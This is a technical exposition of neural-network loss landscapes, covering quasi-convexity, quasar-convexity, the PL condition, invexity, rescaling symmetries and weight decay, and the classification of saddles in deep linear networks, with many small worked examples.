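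The proof relies on σ being increasing. If w · x is larger than w* · x, the output on that example is too high, and lowering w · x reduces both the error and the gap between w · x and w* · x. The gradient on each example therefore has a non-negative inner product with w − w*, and so does the average over all examples. Because the result covers every ε, every stationary point in this ball of weights is a global minimum.

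The error is still not quasi-convex in general. For inputs (0, −log 4) and (−log 4, 0), both with the answer 1/5, the error is about 0.017 at w = (3, 1) and w = (1, 3), but about 0.020 at their midpoint, (2, 2). These inputs are longer than 1, but halving them and doubling the weights meets the assumption and leaves every error unchanged.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the weights grow. The bound on the number of steps is proportional to κ², which for W = 10 is e²⁰, or about 485 million. If the answers are noisy and equal σ(w* · x) only on average, Hazan and colleagues show that SLQC holds with probability at least 1 − δ at any one w fixed in advance, given at least 8e^(2W)(W + 1)²log(1/δ)/ε² examples.

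In *On the α-loss Landscape in the Logistic Model*, Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues (2020) apply SLQC to another model with one layer of weights. They study classification losses indexed by a number α, where α = 1 is the usual log-loss and larger values come closer to counting errors. The expected loss is convex for α up to 1. As α rises further, their bounds allow ε to grow and the radius ε/κ to shrink, which weakens the guarantee for normalised gradient descent.

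Neither result covers a deep network. Hazan and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden ReLU units to recognise handwritten digits, and the stochastic version of their method performed about as well as Nesterov's accelerated gradient method. The experiment did not test whether the network's loss was SLQC. Even the two-weight loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² is not SLQC at the origin for any ε below 1 when the target is a global minimum, because its gradient there is zero and its loss is 1 above the lowest value.

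### Conditions that involve the gap in loss

The other common conditions have no tolerance band. Let L* be the lowest value of the loss, z a fixed global minimum, and π(w) the global minimum nearest to w. Each inequality in the table must hold at every w. The constants γ, θ and μ are positive, and γ is at most 1.

| Condition | Inequality | If the gradient is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Star-convexity | ∇L(w) · (w − z) ≥ L(w) − L* | 0 ≥ L(w) − L* |
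| Quasar-convexity | ∇L(w) · (w − z) ≥ γ(L(w) − L*) | 0 ≥ γ(L(w) − L*) |
| Aiming condition | ∇L(w) · (w − π(w)) ≥ θ(L(w) − L*) | 0 ≥ θ(L(w) − L*) |
| Restricted secant inequality | ∇L(w) · (w − π(w)) ≥ μ‖w − π(w)‖² | 0 ≥ μ‖w − π(w)‖², so w = π(w) |
| PL condition | ‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ 2μ(L(w) − L*) | 0 ≥ 2μ(L(w) − L*) |

No point has a loss below L*, so each entry in the last column implies L(w) = L*. Every stationary point is therefore a global minimum under any of the five conditions.

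The tangent plane to a convex function at any point w lies on or below the function everywhere. Star-convexity requires each tangent plane to lie on or below the function only at the target point z. Quasar-convexity relaxes this requirement by multiplying the slope of the tangent by 1/γ. On the interval from −5 to 5, log(1 + x²) is quasar-convex with γ = 0.59, but it is not star-convex. No γ works on the whole line, because the function grows without bound while x times its slope stays below 2.

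According to Martínez-Rubio (2025), in *Smooth Quasar-Convex Optimization with Constraints*, Hardt, Ma and Recht introduced this class as "weak quasi-convexity", and Hinder, Sidford and Sohoni later coined the name "quasar-convexity". The older name is easy to confuse with the ρ-weak quasi-convexity discussed earlier, which allows strict saddles.

#### Which conditions imply which

Star-convexity is quasar-convexity with γ = 1, so it implies quasar-convexity for every smaller γ. If ‖∇L‖ never exceeds G, quasar-convexity implies SLQC for every ε, with κ = G/γ. This is because, wherever L(w) exceeds L(z) by more than ε, ∇L(w) · (w − z) exceeds γε, and γε is at least (ε/κ)‖∇L(w)‖.

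In more than one dimension, quasar-convexity does not imply quasi-convexity. The function x²y² is star-convex relative to the origin, and therefore quasar-convex, because the inner product of its gradient with w = (x, y) is 4x²y², which is at least x²y². But it is zero at (t, 0) and (0, t) and equals t⁴/16 at their midpoint, so it is not quasi-convex on any ball around the origin. The converse also fails, since log(1 + x²) is quasi-convex on the whole line but not quasar-convex there.

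The aiming condition, which Gruntkowska and colleagues credit to Liu and colleagues, is the same as quasar-convexity when there is only one global minimum, except that it allows larger constants. When there are several global minima, the choice of target matters. An example is the function (r − 1)², where r is the distance from the origin in the plane, on the ring between r = ½ and r = 3/2. Its global minima form the circle r = 1. The gradient points directly away from the nearest minimum, and the aiming condition holds with θ = 2. However, quasar-convexity relative to the fixed target (1, 0) fails at (−0.8, 0), because the downhill direction there points away from the target, towards (−1, 0).

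If the gradient changes at a rate of at most β, the restricted secant inequality is the strongest of the three conditions that do not need a fixed target. The loss then satisfies L(w) − L* ≤ (β/2)‖w − π(w)‖², and substituting this bound into the restricted secant inequality gives the aiming condition with θ = 2μ/β. The inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so the restricted secant inequality also implies ‖∇L(w)‖ ≥ μ‖w − π(w)‖. Squaring this and applying the same bound gives the PL condition with the constant μ²/β. Conversely, aiming implies a restricted secant inequality if the loss also grows at least quadratically with the distance from π(w).

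The PL condition uses only the size of the gradient, so it permits a curved valley. The function

½(y − x²)²

satisfies it on the whole plane with μ = 1, because its squared gradient is (y − x²)²(1 + 4x²). Its global minima form the parabola y = x². At (1, 1.5) the downhill direction is (1, −0.5), which leads away from the global minimum at the origin, and every other fixed target on the parabola has similar exceptions. The PL condition therefore does not imply quasar-convexity. It does not imply quasi-convexity either, since (−1, 1) and (1, 1) have zero loss but their midpoint does not. Even aiming fails, because at (0, y) with y above ½ it would need θ ≤ 1/y, and y can be as large as we like. Gruntkowska and colleagues list the PL condition as excluding more than one global minimum, but this example has infinitely many. Its tolerance of curved valleys is one reason theorists use the PL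 condition for wide networks.

Star-convexity does not imply the PL condition. For example, the loss x²y² is star-convex about the origin, but its squared gradient norm is 4(x² + y²) times the loss, and this factor approaches zero near the origin.

### Invexity

All five conditions in the table are special cases of invexity. In its original form, due to Hanson, a differentiable loss is invex if there is some vector-valued function h, the kernel, such that for all v and w

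L(v) − L(w) ≥ h(v, w) · ∇L(w).

Choosing h(v, w) = v − w gives convexity. If h can be any function, L is invex exactly when every stationary point is a global minimum. Ben-Israel and Mond (1986), in *What is Invexity?*, give a short proof of this theorem, which they credit to Craven and Glover (1985), in *Invex functions and duality*.

In one direction, if ∇L(w) = 0, the right side of the inequality is zero and L(v) ≥ L(w) for every v. For the other direction, suppose that every stationary point is a global minimum. Set h(v, w) = 0 wherever ∇L(w) = 0. Everywhere else, set

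h(v, w) = (L(v) − L(w))∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖².

The product h(v, w) · ∇L(w) then equals L(v) − L(w), so the inequality holds.

A function with no stationary points, such as log(1 + e^(−w)), is automatically invex, so invexity does not guarantee that a minimum exists. It does not imply quasi-convexity either. Ben-Israel and Mond give the example x³ + x − 10y³ − y, which has no stationary points. This function falls from 0 at the origin to −1 at (2, 1), but its slope at the origin towards (2, 1) is positive, which quasi-convexity rules out. Conversely, x³ is quasi-convex but not invex. For quasi-convex functions, invexity and pseudoconvexity coincide, by the equivalence that Ivanov proves.

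*Invex Functions (The Smooth Case)* explains that "invex" is short for "invariant convex", because a convex function stays invex under a suitable change of variables. This way of constructing invex functions is relevant to neural networks. Let Φ(w) list a network's outputs on n training examples, one per example, and let the loss be a convex function C of those outputs, such as the squared error. The gradient of the loss is Jᵀ∇C, where ∇C is the gradient of C with respect to the outputs and J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If J has rank n, so that small changes in the weights can move the n outputs in any combination, then Jᵀ∇C can be zero only if ∇C is zero, which means the outputs minimise C. The loss is therefore invex if J has rank n at every w.

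In the two-weight network with one example, the output is w₁w₂ and J is the row (w₂, w₁). J has rank 1 everywhere except at the origin, which is the saddle.

### Why the conditions do not carry over to sums

A condition that holds for the loss on each example can fail for the training loss, which is the average of those losses. The functions 1 − e^(−(x + 5)²) and 1 − e^(−(x − 5)²) are both invex, since each has a single stationary point, at its minimum. Their sum is not invex, because it has a stationary point at 0, where it is almost 2, although it is only about 1 near −5 and 5.

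Martínez-Rubio reports an argument by Nesterov that explains why such failures are unavoidable. Suppose that a class of functions contains all linear functions, that it is closed under addition and multiplication by positive numbers, and that every stationary point of every member is a global minimum. Take any member L and any point w, and subtract the linear function ∇L(w) · v from L(v). The result is in the class and has zero gradient at v = w, so w is its global minimum. Rearranging gives

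L(v) ≥ L(w) + ∇L(w) · (v − w) for every v,

which is the definition of convexity for a differentiable function. Any such class therefore contains only convex functions.

The sum of a quasar-convex function and a simple convex one need not be quasar-convex. Martínez-Rubio's example is (x² + 1/8)^(1/6), which is quasar-convex with γ = ½ between −5 and 5. Adding 0.01(x + 12.23)² creates a local maximum at about x = −2, so the sum is not quasar-convex on that interval. Weight decay also adds a quadratic, centred at zero, so a condition proved for the unpenalised loss may not hold for the penalised one.

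If each example's loss is quasar-convex with the same γ and the same z, their sum is too, because the inequalities can be added. The proof for the sigmoid unit works in a similar way, because one w* fits every example exactly. If no common w* exists, the number of local minima of a sum of quasi-convex functions may grow exponentially with the dimension, according to a result by Auer and colleagues that Hazan and colleagues cite.

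### The circularity objection

Assuming invexity assumes the conclusion, as does ruling out stationary points that are not minima. The kernel in Hanson's definition does not avoid this problem, because the formula for h contains L(v) − L(w), the difference whose sign is in question. Every condition in the table implies invexity, so they may all seem to have the same problem.

*Invex Functions (The Smooth Case)* notes that every differentiable function satisfies the related condition of "quasi-invexity" if the kernel is not specified, since a kernel of zero always works. *A critical view on invexity* criticizes many papers on invexity for unclear definitions, trivial statements and wrong proofs.

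The objection succeeds only against those who assume invexity without independent support. The result for the sigmoid unit rests on the premises that σ increases and that some weights fit the data, neither of which involves stationary points. One can also compute or prove the rank of J without first classifying the stationary points. Martínez-Rubio lists other models for which researchers have proved quasar-convexity, including some linear dynamical systems and several generalised linear models, the family to which the sigmoid unit belongs.

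Measurements can also provide evidence that z is a minimum. If ∇L(w) · (w − z) ≥ 0 at every w in a ball around z, the loss never falls along a straight line leading out of z, so no point in the ball has a lower loss than z. One can check this condition at points other than z without knowing what kind of point z is. For x³ with z = 0, the product is 3x³, which is negative for every x < 0, so the condition fails, as it should at an inflection point. A single negative value refutes the condition for every ball around z that contains the measured point. No finite set of values can prove it, however, and measurements taken during training cover only a thin path through the weight space.

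Most of the conditions also imply more than the conclusion itself. Under the PL condition, if the gradient changes at a rate of at most β, a gradient step with learning rate 1/β lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L(w)‖²/(2β). Each step therefore multiplies the gap L(w) − L* by at most 1 − μ/β. If μ/β is 0.01, 688 steps reduce the gap at least a thousandfold. If a run makes slower progress, the condition does not hold for those constants.

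For quasar-convex losses on a bounded convex set of diameter D, Martínez-Rubio proves that gradient descent, with each step projected back into the set, comes within ε of the lowest loss after on the order of βD²/(γ²ε) steps. An accelerated method needs on the order of √(βD²/ε)/γ gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is close to the best possible.

Training usually stops where the gradient is small but not zero. The PL condition and quasar-convexity still bound the gap between the loss and its minimum there, but invexity alone does not. For example, log(1 + x²) is invex with a minimum of 0, but at x = 1000 its slope is only 0.002 and its value is 13.8. Under the PL condition, the gap is at most ‖∇L(w)‖²/(2μ), so with μ = 0.1 and a gradient of length 0.01, the loss is within 0.0005 of its minimum. Quasar-convexity gives the bound ‖∇L(w)‖‖w − z‖/γ, which also requires an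 estimate of the distance to the target z.

None of this justifies assuming that such a condition holds over a network's whole loss. The saddle at the origin of the two-weight loss violates all five conditions in the table, as would a stationary saddle in any larger network. The conditions can hold only on regions that exclude such points, so anyone who relies on one of them must identify the region and show that training enters it and stays there.

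## Why symmetric and over-parameterised networks break quasi-convexity at their minima

In the smallest network, the loss is not quasi-convex near any global minimum, because the minima form a curved line and the minima of a quasi-convex function must form a convex set. This is true even though the PL condition holds on a simple region that contains every global minimum. Larger networks usually have curved sets of minima too, because many settings of the weights compute the same outputs.

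### The two-weight network

Write a and b for the two weights, and halve the loss to simplify the derivatives:

f(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

The global minima still form the hyperbola ab = 1, and the origin is still a strict saddle, where the Hessian now has eigenvalues 1 and −1. At each minimum, the eigenvalues are a² + b² across the valley and 0 along it.

The gradient is (ab − 1)(b, a), so its squared length is

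‖∇f‖² = (ab − 1)²(a² + b²) = 2(a² + b²)f(a, b).

f therefore satisfies the PL inequality with μ = 1 wherever a² + b² is at least 1. Every point on the hyperbola is at least √2 from the origin, so this region includes all the minima. It excludes the saddle, and every stationary point in it is a global minimum.

If f were quasi-convex on a ball around a minimum, the minima in that ball would form a convex set, because they are the sublevel set at height 0. But the midpoint of two distinct points on one branch of the hyperbola xy = 1 lies off the hyperbola. For example, (1.1, 1/1.1) and (1/1.1, 1.1) both have zero loss, while their midpoint, about (1.0045, 1.0045), has a loss of about 0.00004. The midpoint's loss shrinks quickly as the two points approach each other, but it stays positive as long as they are distinct, so f is not quasi-convex on any ball around (1, 1).

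When both weights are positive, f is quasi-convex near every point where ab < 1, because the sublevel sets there have the form ab ≥ c and are convex. It is not quasi-convex near any point where ab ≥ 1, which includes the minima at ab = 1. A training run that starts from small positive weights can therefore stay in the region where the loss is locally quasi-convex at every step and still converge to a minimum near which it is not.

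If we hold b fixed, f is a parabola in a, or constant if b = 0, and the same is true with a and b exchanged. Rister and Rubin (2016), in *Piecewise convexity of artificial neural networks*, generalise this to ReLU networks, proving that the loss as a function of one layer's weights is convex on each of finitely many pieces. Its stationary points are therefore "partial minima", where no change to a single layer lowers the loss within a piece. The saddle at the origin is also a partial minimum, since f equals ½ along both axes, so convexity in each layer does not show that a stationary point is a minimum.

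### Rescaling and swapping units

Replacing (a, b) with (ca, b/c) leaves the product ab unchanged. ReLU units have the same symmetry. A unit with incoming weights u, including any bias, and outgoing weights v contributes v·relu(u · x) to the next layer. Multiplying u by a positive number c and dividing v by c does not change this contribution, so the loss is constant along a hyperbola in weight space.

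This symmetry rules out quasi-convexity near almost every local minimum of a ReLU network with a linear output layer, if the loss is squared error without weight decay. Suppose that w is a local minimum and that some unit in the last hidden layer contributes to the output on at least one training example. The rescaled weights (cu, v/c) and (u/c, cv) have the same loss as w. Their midpoint is (mu, mv), where m = (c + 1/c)/2 is slightly above 1 when c is close to 1. The unit's contribution there is m² times as large. If the loss were quasi-convex near w, it would be no higher at the midpoint than at w, and it can't be lower because w is a local minimum. The loss would then be constant as m² varied over a short interval. But squared error is a quadratic function of m² with a positive leading coefficient, so it can't be constant on any interval.

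The first half of this argument also applies at points that are not minima, and to units in any hidden layer. If the loss is quasi-convex near w, scaling up u and v by the same small factor cannot raise the loss. A single gradient can therefore be enough to rule out quasi-convexity. If u · ∇ᵤL + v · ∇ᵥL is positive at w for any hidden ReLU unit, the loss is not quasi-convex on any ball around w.

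Swapping two hidden units, together with all their weights, also leaves the outputs unchanged. This creates a separate copy of each minimum instead of a curve of minima. For instance, the network relu(x) + relu(−x) has incoming weights 1 and −1 and computes |x|. Swapping the units changes the weights to −1 and 1. At the midpoint between these two settings, both weights are 0, so the network outputs 0 for every x. If the training examples are x = 1 and x = −1, both with the answer 1, the mean squared error is 0 at the two minima and 1 at the midpoint. This rules out quasi-convexity only on regions that contain both copies.

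Continuous and permutation symmetries also affect the Hessian differently. The gradient is zero all along a curve of minima, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue in the direction of the curve. Kühn and Rosenow (2026) derive this for every continuous symmetry of the loss, at any stationary point, in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*. They note that permutations are not continuous and so produce no zero eigenvalues.

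### Spare weights

A network can also have a continuous set of minima because it has more weights than training examples. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) considers a network with smooth units, one output, n weights and d examples, where n > d. Fitting each example exactly imposes one equation on the weights, so if the network can fit them all, its global minima generically form a smooth set of dimension n − d. With 1,000 weights and 100 examples, this set has 900 dimensions. At each point in the set, the Hessian has d positive eigenvalues and n − d zero ones.

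"Generically" allows for an arbitrarily small change to the answers in the training set. In the two-weight network, if the right answer is 0 instead of 1, the minima are the two axes, which do not form a smooth curve at the origin because they cross there. Changing the answer to any nonzero number, however small, turns the cross into a smooth hyperbola.

Whether extra weights break quasi-convexity depends on whether the set of minima curves. Linear regression with more weights than examples has a flat set of minima and a convex loss. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) use curvature of this set to explain, in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, why over-parameterised losses are generally not convex even near their minima. They prove that the loss is non-convex near a zero-loss point if, for at least one example, the matrix of second derivatives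 of the network's output has rank above 2n, where n is now the number of examples.

The same rank condition rules out quasi-convexity if J, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs, has rank n. Let rᵢ be the error on example i and Hᵢ the second-derivative matrix of that output. For the loss ½Σrᵢ², the Hessian is

JᵀJ + Σᵢ rᵢHᵢ.

Suppose Hᵢ has rank above 2n for some i. Then at least n + 1 of its eigenvalues have the same sign. Because J has rank n, we can find points arbitrarily close to the minimum where only rᵢ is non-zero, with its sign chosen so that rᵢHᵢ has negative curvature throughout an (n + 1)-dimensional space of directions. Requiring Jd = 0 imposes only n linear equations, so some non-zero d in that space satisfies them. At such a point, the slope of the loss along d is zero and its curvature is negative, because JᵀJ contributes nothing, so the loss falls in both directions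 along d.

The condition is sufficient for quasi-convexity to fail, but not necessary. In the two-weight network, n is 1 and the second-derivative matrix of ab has rank 2, which is just too low to meet the condition, but quasi-convexity still fails.

### Local theory for sets of minima

The usual theory of convergence near a minimum assumes a Hessian with only positive eigenvalues, which is impossible if the minimum belongs to a curve of minima. Rebjock and Boumal (2023), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, compare four conditions that can take its place. Let p be a local minimum and S the set of all local minima with the same loss as p. Each condition applies in some neighbourhood of p, with a constant μ > 0 in the first three:

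- **PL condition:** the PL inequality, with L(p) in place of the lowest loss L*.
- **Error bound:** ‖∇L(w)‖ is at least μ times the distance from w to S.
- **Quadratic growth:** L(w) − L(p) is at least μ/2 times the squared distance from w to S.
- **Morse–Bott property:** S is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent, and the Hessian is zero only in directions tangent to S.

Rebjock and Boumal prove that the four conditions are equivalent for twice continuously differentiable losses, except that the constant and the neighbourhood may shrink slightly. The hyperbola has the Morse–Bott property because the Hessian's only zero eigenvalue at each minimum belongs to the direction along the curve. The crossed axes, which appear when the answer is 0, lack this property at the origin, so the PL condition fails there. *Sharper Convergence Rates for Nonconvex Optimisation via Reduction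 Mappings* (2025) points out that the Morse–Bott property is especially relevant to problems whose symmetries produce non-isolated minimisers.

All four conditions allow S to curve, whereas quasi-convexity requires it to be flat. However, a flat S does not guarantee quasi-convexity. Near the origin, the minima of y²(1 + x) lie on the straight line y = 0, and the function satisfies the PL condition. But its sublevel sets narrow as x increases, with boundaries that curve inwards, so it is not quasi-convex.

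The Morse–Bott property also suggests a way to complete the second-order test when some eigenvalues are zero. Suppose the stationary points near p form a smooth set of dimension k, and the Hessian at p has exactly k zero eigenvalues and no negative ones. The gradient is zero on this set, so the loss is constant there. Every other nearby point lies in a direction of positive curvature from the closest stationary point, so its loss is higher, and p is a local minimum. At a minimum on the hyperbola, k = 1 and one eigenvalue is zero, so the test succeeds. The origin is an isolated stationary point of x³ + y², so k = 0, but the Hessian there has one zero eigenvalue, so the test does not apply.

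#### The PL condition in wide networks

For the loss ½Σrᵢ², the gradient is Jᵀr, so its squared length is rᵀJJᵀr. This is at least 2λ times the loss, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ. The PL condition therefore holds wherever λ stays above some μ > 0. In the two-weight network, JJᵀ is the single number a² + b².

Liu, Zhu and Belkin use this to prove that sufficiently wide networks satisfy the PL condition in a ball of radius R around random initial weights. They assume that the units are smooth (which excludes ReLU), that the slope of the output activation stays away from zero, and that JJᵀ has only positive eigenvalues at the initial weights. Width helps because the second derivatives of a wide network's outputs are small, so J changes little within the ball. The required width grows with the number of examples and with R raised to a power that increases with depth.

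The ball must also be large enough to contain the training run. With infinitely small steps, a run under the PL condition travels a distance of at most √(2L₀/μ), where L₀ is the initial loss, so a ball of at least this radius contains a zero-loss point and the whole path to it. The theorem gives both a region and a reason for training to stay in it, which assuming local quasi-convexity alone does not. The theorem does not cover the whole weight space, and Liu, Zhu and Belkin claim the condition only for most of it.

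A network with more units than it needs can still fail the PL condition. In *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) studied networks that sum the outputs of ReLU units, with all outgoing weights fixed at 1 to remove the rescaling symmetry. A student network is trained to imitate a teacher network, and the loss is the expected squared error over Gaussian inputs. If the two networks have the same number of units, the loss is strongly convex, and therefore quasi-convex, around its global minima. If the student has even one more unit than the teacher, both local convexity and the local PL condition fail.

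In the simplest case, the teacher has one unit with weights t, and the student has two with weights t/2 + d and t/2 − d, where d is small and orthogonal to t. The student's output is wrong only on inputs that activate exactly one of its two units. The probability of such an input is proportional to ‖d‖, and the squared error on it is of order ‖d‖², so the loss is of order ‖d‖³. This is slower than the quadratic growth that the PL condition requires, so the condition fails. This is compatible with the result for wide networks, which concerns a finite training set. When the loss averages over infinitely many inputs, no finite number of weights can make J's rank equal to the number of examples.

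#### Stochastic gradient descent near a set of minima

Ko and Li (2022), in *A Local Convergence Theory for the Stochastic Gradient Descent Method*, use a weaker assumption about direction. Near a bounded, closed set of global minima, the downhill direction must never point away from the nearest minimum. For learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, they prove a lower bound on the probability that a run stays near the set, which rises as the starting point gets closer to it. If the downhill direction always leads strictly closer, runs that stay near the set converge to a global minimum.

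The hyperbola does not meet this assumption, because it is unbounded and any bounded piece of it has an end. Just past that end, on the side where ab > 1, the downhill direction points away from the end point, which is the nearest minimum in the piece. Rescaling makes the set of minima of a ReLU network unbounded in the same way, so the result does not apply directly to these networks.

### Which symmetries explain the near-zero eigenvalues

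Trained networks typically have far more near-zero Hessian eigenvalues than can be explained by rescaling, which accounts for only one per hidden unit. Kühn and Rosenow attribute the rest to symmetries that ReLU units break only slightly. In a linear network with two layers, inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the layers leaves the output unchanged. With 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, this symmetry makes 400 of the 460 eigenvalues zero at a minimum. Kühn and Rosenow then turned the linear units into ReLUs by shrinking their response to negative inputs by a fraction ε and raising ε from 0 to 1. The 20 eigenvalues due to rescaling remained zero. Nearly all of the other 380 grew in proportion to ε² and were still small at ε = 1.

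They also examined a ReLU network with 410,880 weights, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A linear version of the network had 900 directions of high curvature, and the leading 5,000 eigenvectors of the ReLU network's Hessian covered about 95% of them. The remaining 400,000 or so eigenvectors must therefore lie almost entirely in directions that are flat in the linear version. Some of those directions are flat because the inputs vary little along them, so symmetry is not the only cause of the flatness.

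Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, also appeals to symmetry but argues that symmetries of the weights are not enough to explain the Hessian's eigenvalues. In one regression problem, the trained network's Hessian has repeated eigenvalues that rescaling and permutation do not explain. The cluster of eigenvalues near zero also persists when examples far outnumber weights, so counting spare weights, as Cooper does, doesn't explain it either. Arjevani instead compares the network with a nearby reference whose Hessian has exact symmetries and many zero eigenvalues. Removing the final layer's bias, for example, gives such a reference. Restoring the bias breaks those symmetries and separates some of the eigenvalues.

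This disagreement affects the second-order test but not the case against quasi-convexity, which requires only one exact rescaling curve. A small positive eigenvalue is evidence for a minimum, while an exact zero is inconclusive unless a set of stationary points accounts for it. The two can be hard to tell apart numerically.

### Weight decay

Weight decay breaks the rescaling symmetry, because it penalises (ca, b/c) differently for different c. With 0 < λ < 1, the two-weight loss becomes

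½(ab − 1)² + (λ/2)(a² + b²).

The origin is still a strict saddle, with eigenvalues 1 + λ and λ − 1. The only other stationary points are (√(1 − λ), √(1 − λ)) and its negative. At both, the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 − 2λ across the old valley and 2λ along it. Both eigenvalues are positive, so these points are isolated minima and the loss is convex, and therefore quasi-convex, on some ball around each. But at these minima the network outputs 1 − λ instead of the correct output, 1.

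The loss is quasi-convex only on a small ball around the minimum. At a point (m, m) beyond the minimum, the gradient lies along the diagonal and the curvature at right angles to it is 1 + λ − m². When m² exceeds 1 + λ, this curvature is negative and quasi-convexity fails. Along the diagonal, the failure begins at a distance of √2(√(1 + λ) − √(1 − λ)), or roughly 1.4λ, from the minimum. With λ = 0.0001, the loss is therefore not quasi-convex on any ball around the minimum with a radius above about 0.00014.

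A spare unit makes the minima non-isolated again. Suppose a ReLU network with weight decay is at a local minimum where one unit in the last hidden layer, with weights u and v, contributes to the output, and another has only zero weights. We can change the first unit's weights to u cos θ and v cos θ, and the second's to u sin θ and v sin θ, for any θ from 0° to 90°. Together the units contribute cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 times the original amount, and the penalty does not change, so the loss is constant along a circular arc. Halfway along the straight line from the original weights to another point on the arc, the contribution is only cos²(θ/2) times the original. This raises the penalised squared error, because the original weights were a minimum, so the loss is not quasi-convex near those weights.

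#### Milne's region for ReLU networks

Milne looks for a region in which weight decay outweighs any negative curvature. The networks have K hidden layers of ReLU units, a single output and no biases. Let ℓ be half the mean squared error, r a bound on the length of the inputs, and ‖W‖ the largest factor by which any layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. The region consists of all weights with

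√ℓ · ‖W‖^(K−1) < λ / (√2·K(K + 1)·r).

As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the curvature of ℓ in any direction is at least −√2·K(K + 1)·r·‖W‖^(K−1)·√ℓ. Weight decay adds λ, which makes the curvature of the penalised loss positive inside the region. The penalised loss is therefore strongly convex on each piece where the ReLUs keep their states, though it may have kinks between pieces. Milne uses this to prove that any stationary point in the region is an isolated local minimum if the penalised loss is differentiable there.

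The region includes every weight vector with zero training error. No nonzero vector of this kind is a stationary point of the penalised loss, because shrinking it slightly lowers the penalty to first order and raises the error only to second order.

In fact, the region contains no non-zero stationary points at all. Multiplying one layer's weights by 1 + t multiplies every output by 1 + t. At a stationary point, the resulting change in ℓ must cancel the change in the penalty to first order, so for every layer

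λs² = average of (target − output) × output,

where s² is the sum of that layer's squared weights. The right side is the same for every layer, so s is too. The average size of the error is at most √(2ℓ), and no output exceeds r‖W‖^(K−1)s². Unless s is zero, it follows that √ℓ · ‖W‖^(K−1) is at least λ/(√2·r), which is K(K + 1) times the limit that defines the region. Milne proves that there are no non-zero stationary points in the region for linear networks, and this argument extends the result to the ReLU networks. The theorem about stationary points is correct, but the only one it can certify is a network whose weights are all zero.

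Milne reports that for more complicated networks it was hard to satisfy the bound and still get good test performance. In a small experiment, a network with two hidden units was trained to fit the function x/4 on inputs between −1 and 1, with λ = 0.4. Over 1,000 runs, an average of 87% of the fall in the penalised loss took place inside the region. However, the weight decay was too strong for the network to learn anything. The targets are at most ¼ in size, so the equation above gives 0.4s² ≤ 0.25s², which forces s to be zero. The only stationary point the runs could approach was the network that outputs 0 for every input.

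## Network theorems that tell minima from saddles, and their counterexamples

Theorists have also tried to classify the stationary points of network losses directly, without any form of convexity. Their theorems mostly establish one or both of two properties:

- **No suboptimal local minima:** every local minimum is global.
- **Strict saddles only:** every stationary point that is not a local minimum has a Hessian with a negative eigenvalue.

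Neither property implies that stationary points are minima. The loss ½(ab − 1)² has both properties, but it also has a saddle at the origin. No theorem could rule out such points for standard networks. If a network has hidden layers but no biases, and its units output zero when their input is zero, then the gradient is zero when every weight is zero, and that point is usually a saddle.

The three-weight loss ½(abc − 1)² has no suboptimal local minima, but its saddle at the origin is not strict. Conversely, a loss can have a direction of negative curvature at every stationary point that is not a local minimum and still have a suboptimal local minimum. An example is 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x², which has a suboptimal local minimum at x = −1. Its only stationary point that is not a minimum is the peak at 0, where the second derivative is −24.

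If a loss has both properties, a stationary point whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue must be a local minimum, and therefore a global one, even if some eigenvalues are zero. Applying this to a trained network still requires examining the Hessian or showing that training avoids strict saddles.

### Linear networks

A linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn. It can compute only what a single matrix can, but its loss is not convex in the weights. Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that with two matrices and squared error, every local minimum is global. They placed conditions on the data and assumed that the input and output have the same dimension and that the hidden layer is narrower than both, as in an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input. They conjectured that the result also holds for more than two matrices.

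*Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) proved the conjecture for any depth and any layer widths. Let the columns of X be the training inputs and those of Y the correct outputs. Kawaguchi assumed that the output has no more dimensions than the input, that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, and that YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ has distinct eigenvalues. Real data sets with enough examples can easily meet these conditions. Every local minimum is then global, and every other stationary point is a saddle. All the saddles are strict if the network has two weight matrices, but some are not if it has three or more.

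The earlier argument about convex functions of a network's outputs explains part of this, because it applies equally to the product of the matrices. Where small changes to the weights can move the product in any direction, a stationary point has to minimise the error. If no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, saddles can occur only where the matrices have lost rank, so that there is at least one direction in which the product cannot move to first order.

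#### The three-weight loss

The smallest network with a non-strict saddle has three matrices of size 1 × 1. With one example, whose input and answer are both 1, its loss is

L = ½(abc − 1)²,

and its gradient is (abc − 1)(bc, ac, ab). The gradient is zero if abc = 1, which gives the global minima, or if bc, ac and ab are all zero, which requires at least two of the three weights to be zero. The saddles therefore fill the three coordinate axes, and the loss at each of them is ½.

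At the point (0, 0, c), the only non-zero entries of the Hessian are the two mixed derivatives in a and b, both equal to −c. Its eigenvalues are c, −c and 0. Every point on an axis is therefore a strict saddle except the origin, the non-strict saddle described earlier. The loss falls near the origin only because of the third-order term −abc in the expansion

L = ½ − abc + ½(abc)².

Kawaguchi also shows that a saddle is strict if the product of all the matrices except the first and last has the highest rank that the narrowest hidden layer allows. Here that means b ≠ 0. The condition is not necessary, since (a, 0, 0) is a strict saddle for every non-zero a.

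#### The complete classification

Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, found a necessary and sufficient condition. Wendin and Altafini restate it for networks whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the output. After a change of coordinates, the best linear map is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, which they assume to be distinct. At a stationary point, the product of the weights has some of these entries and zeros in place of the others. The loss is half the sum of the squares of the entries replaced by zeros.

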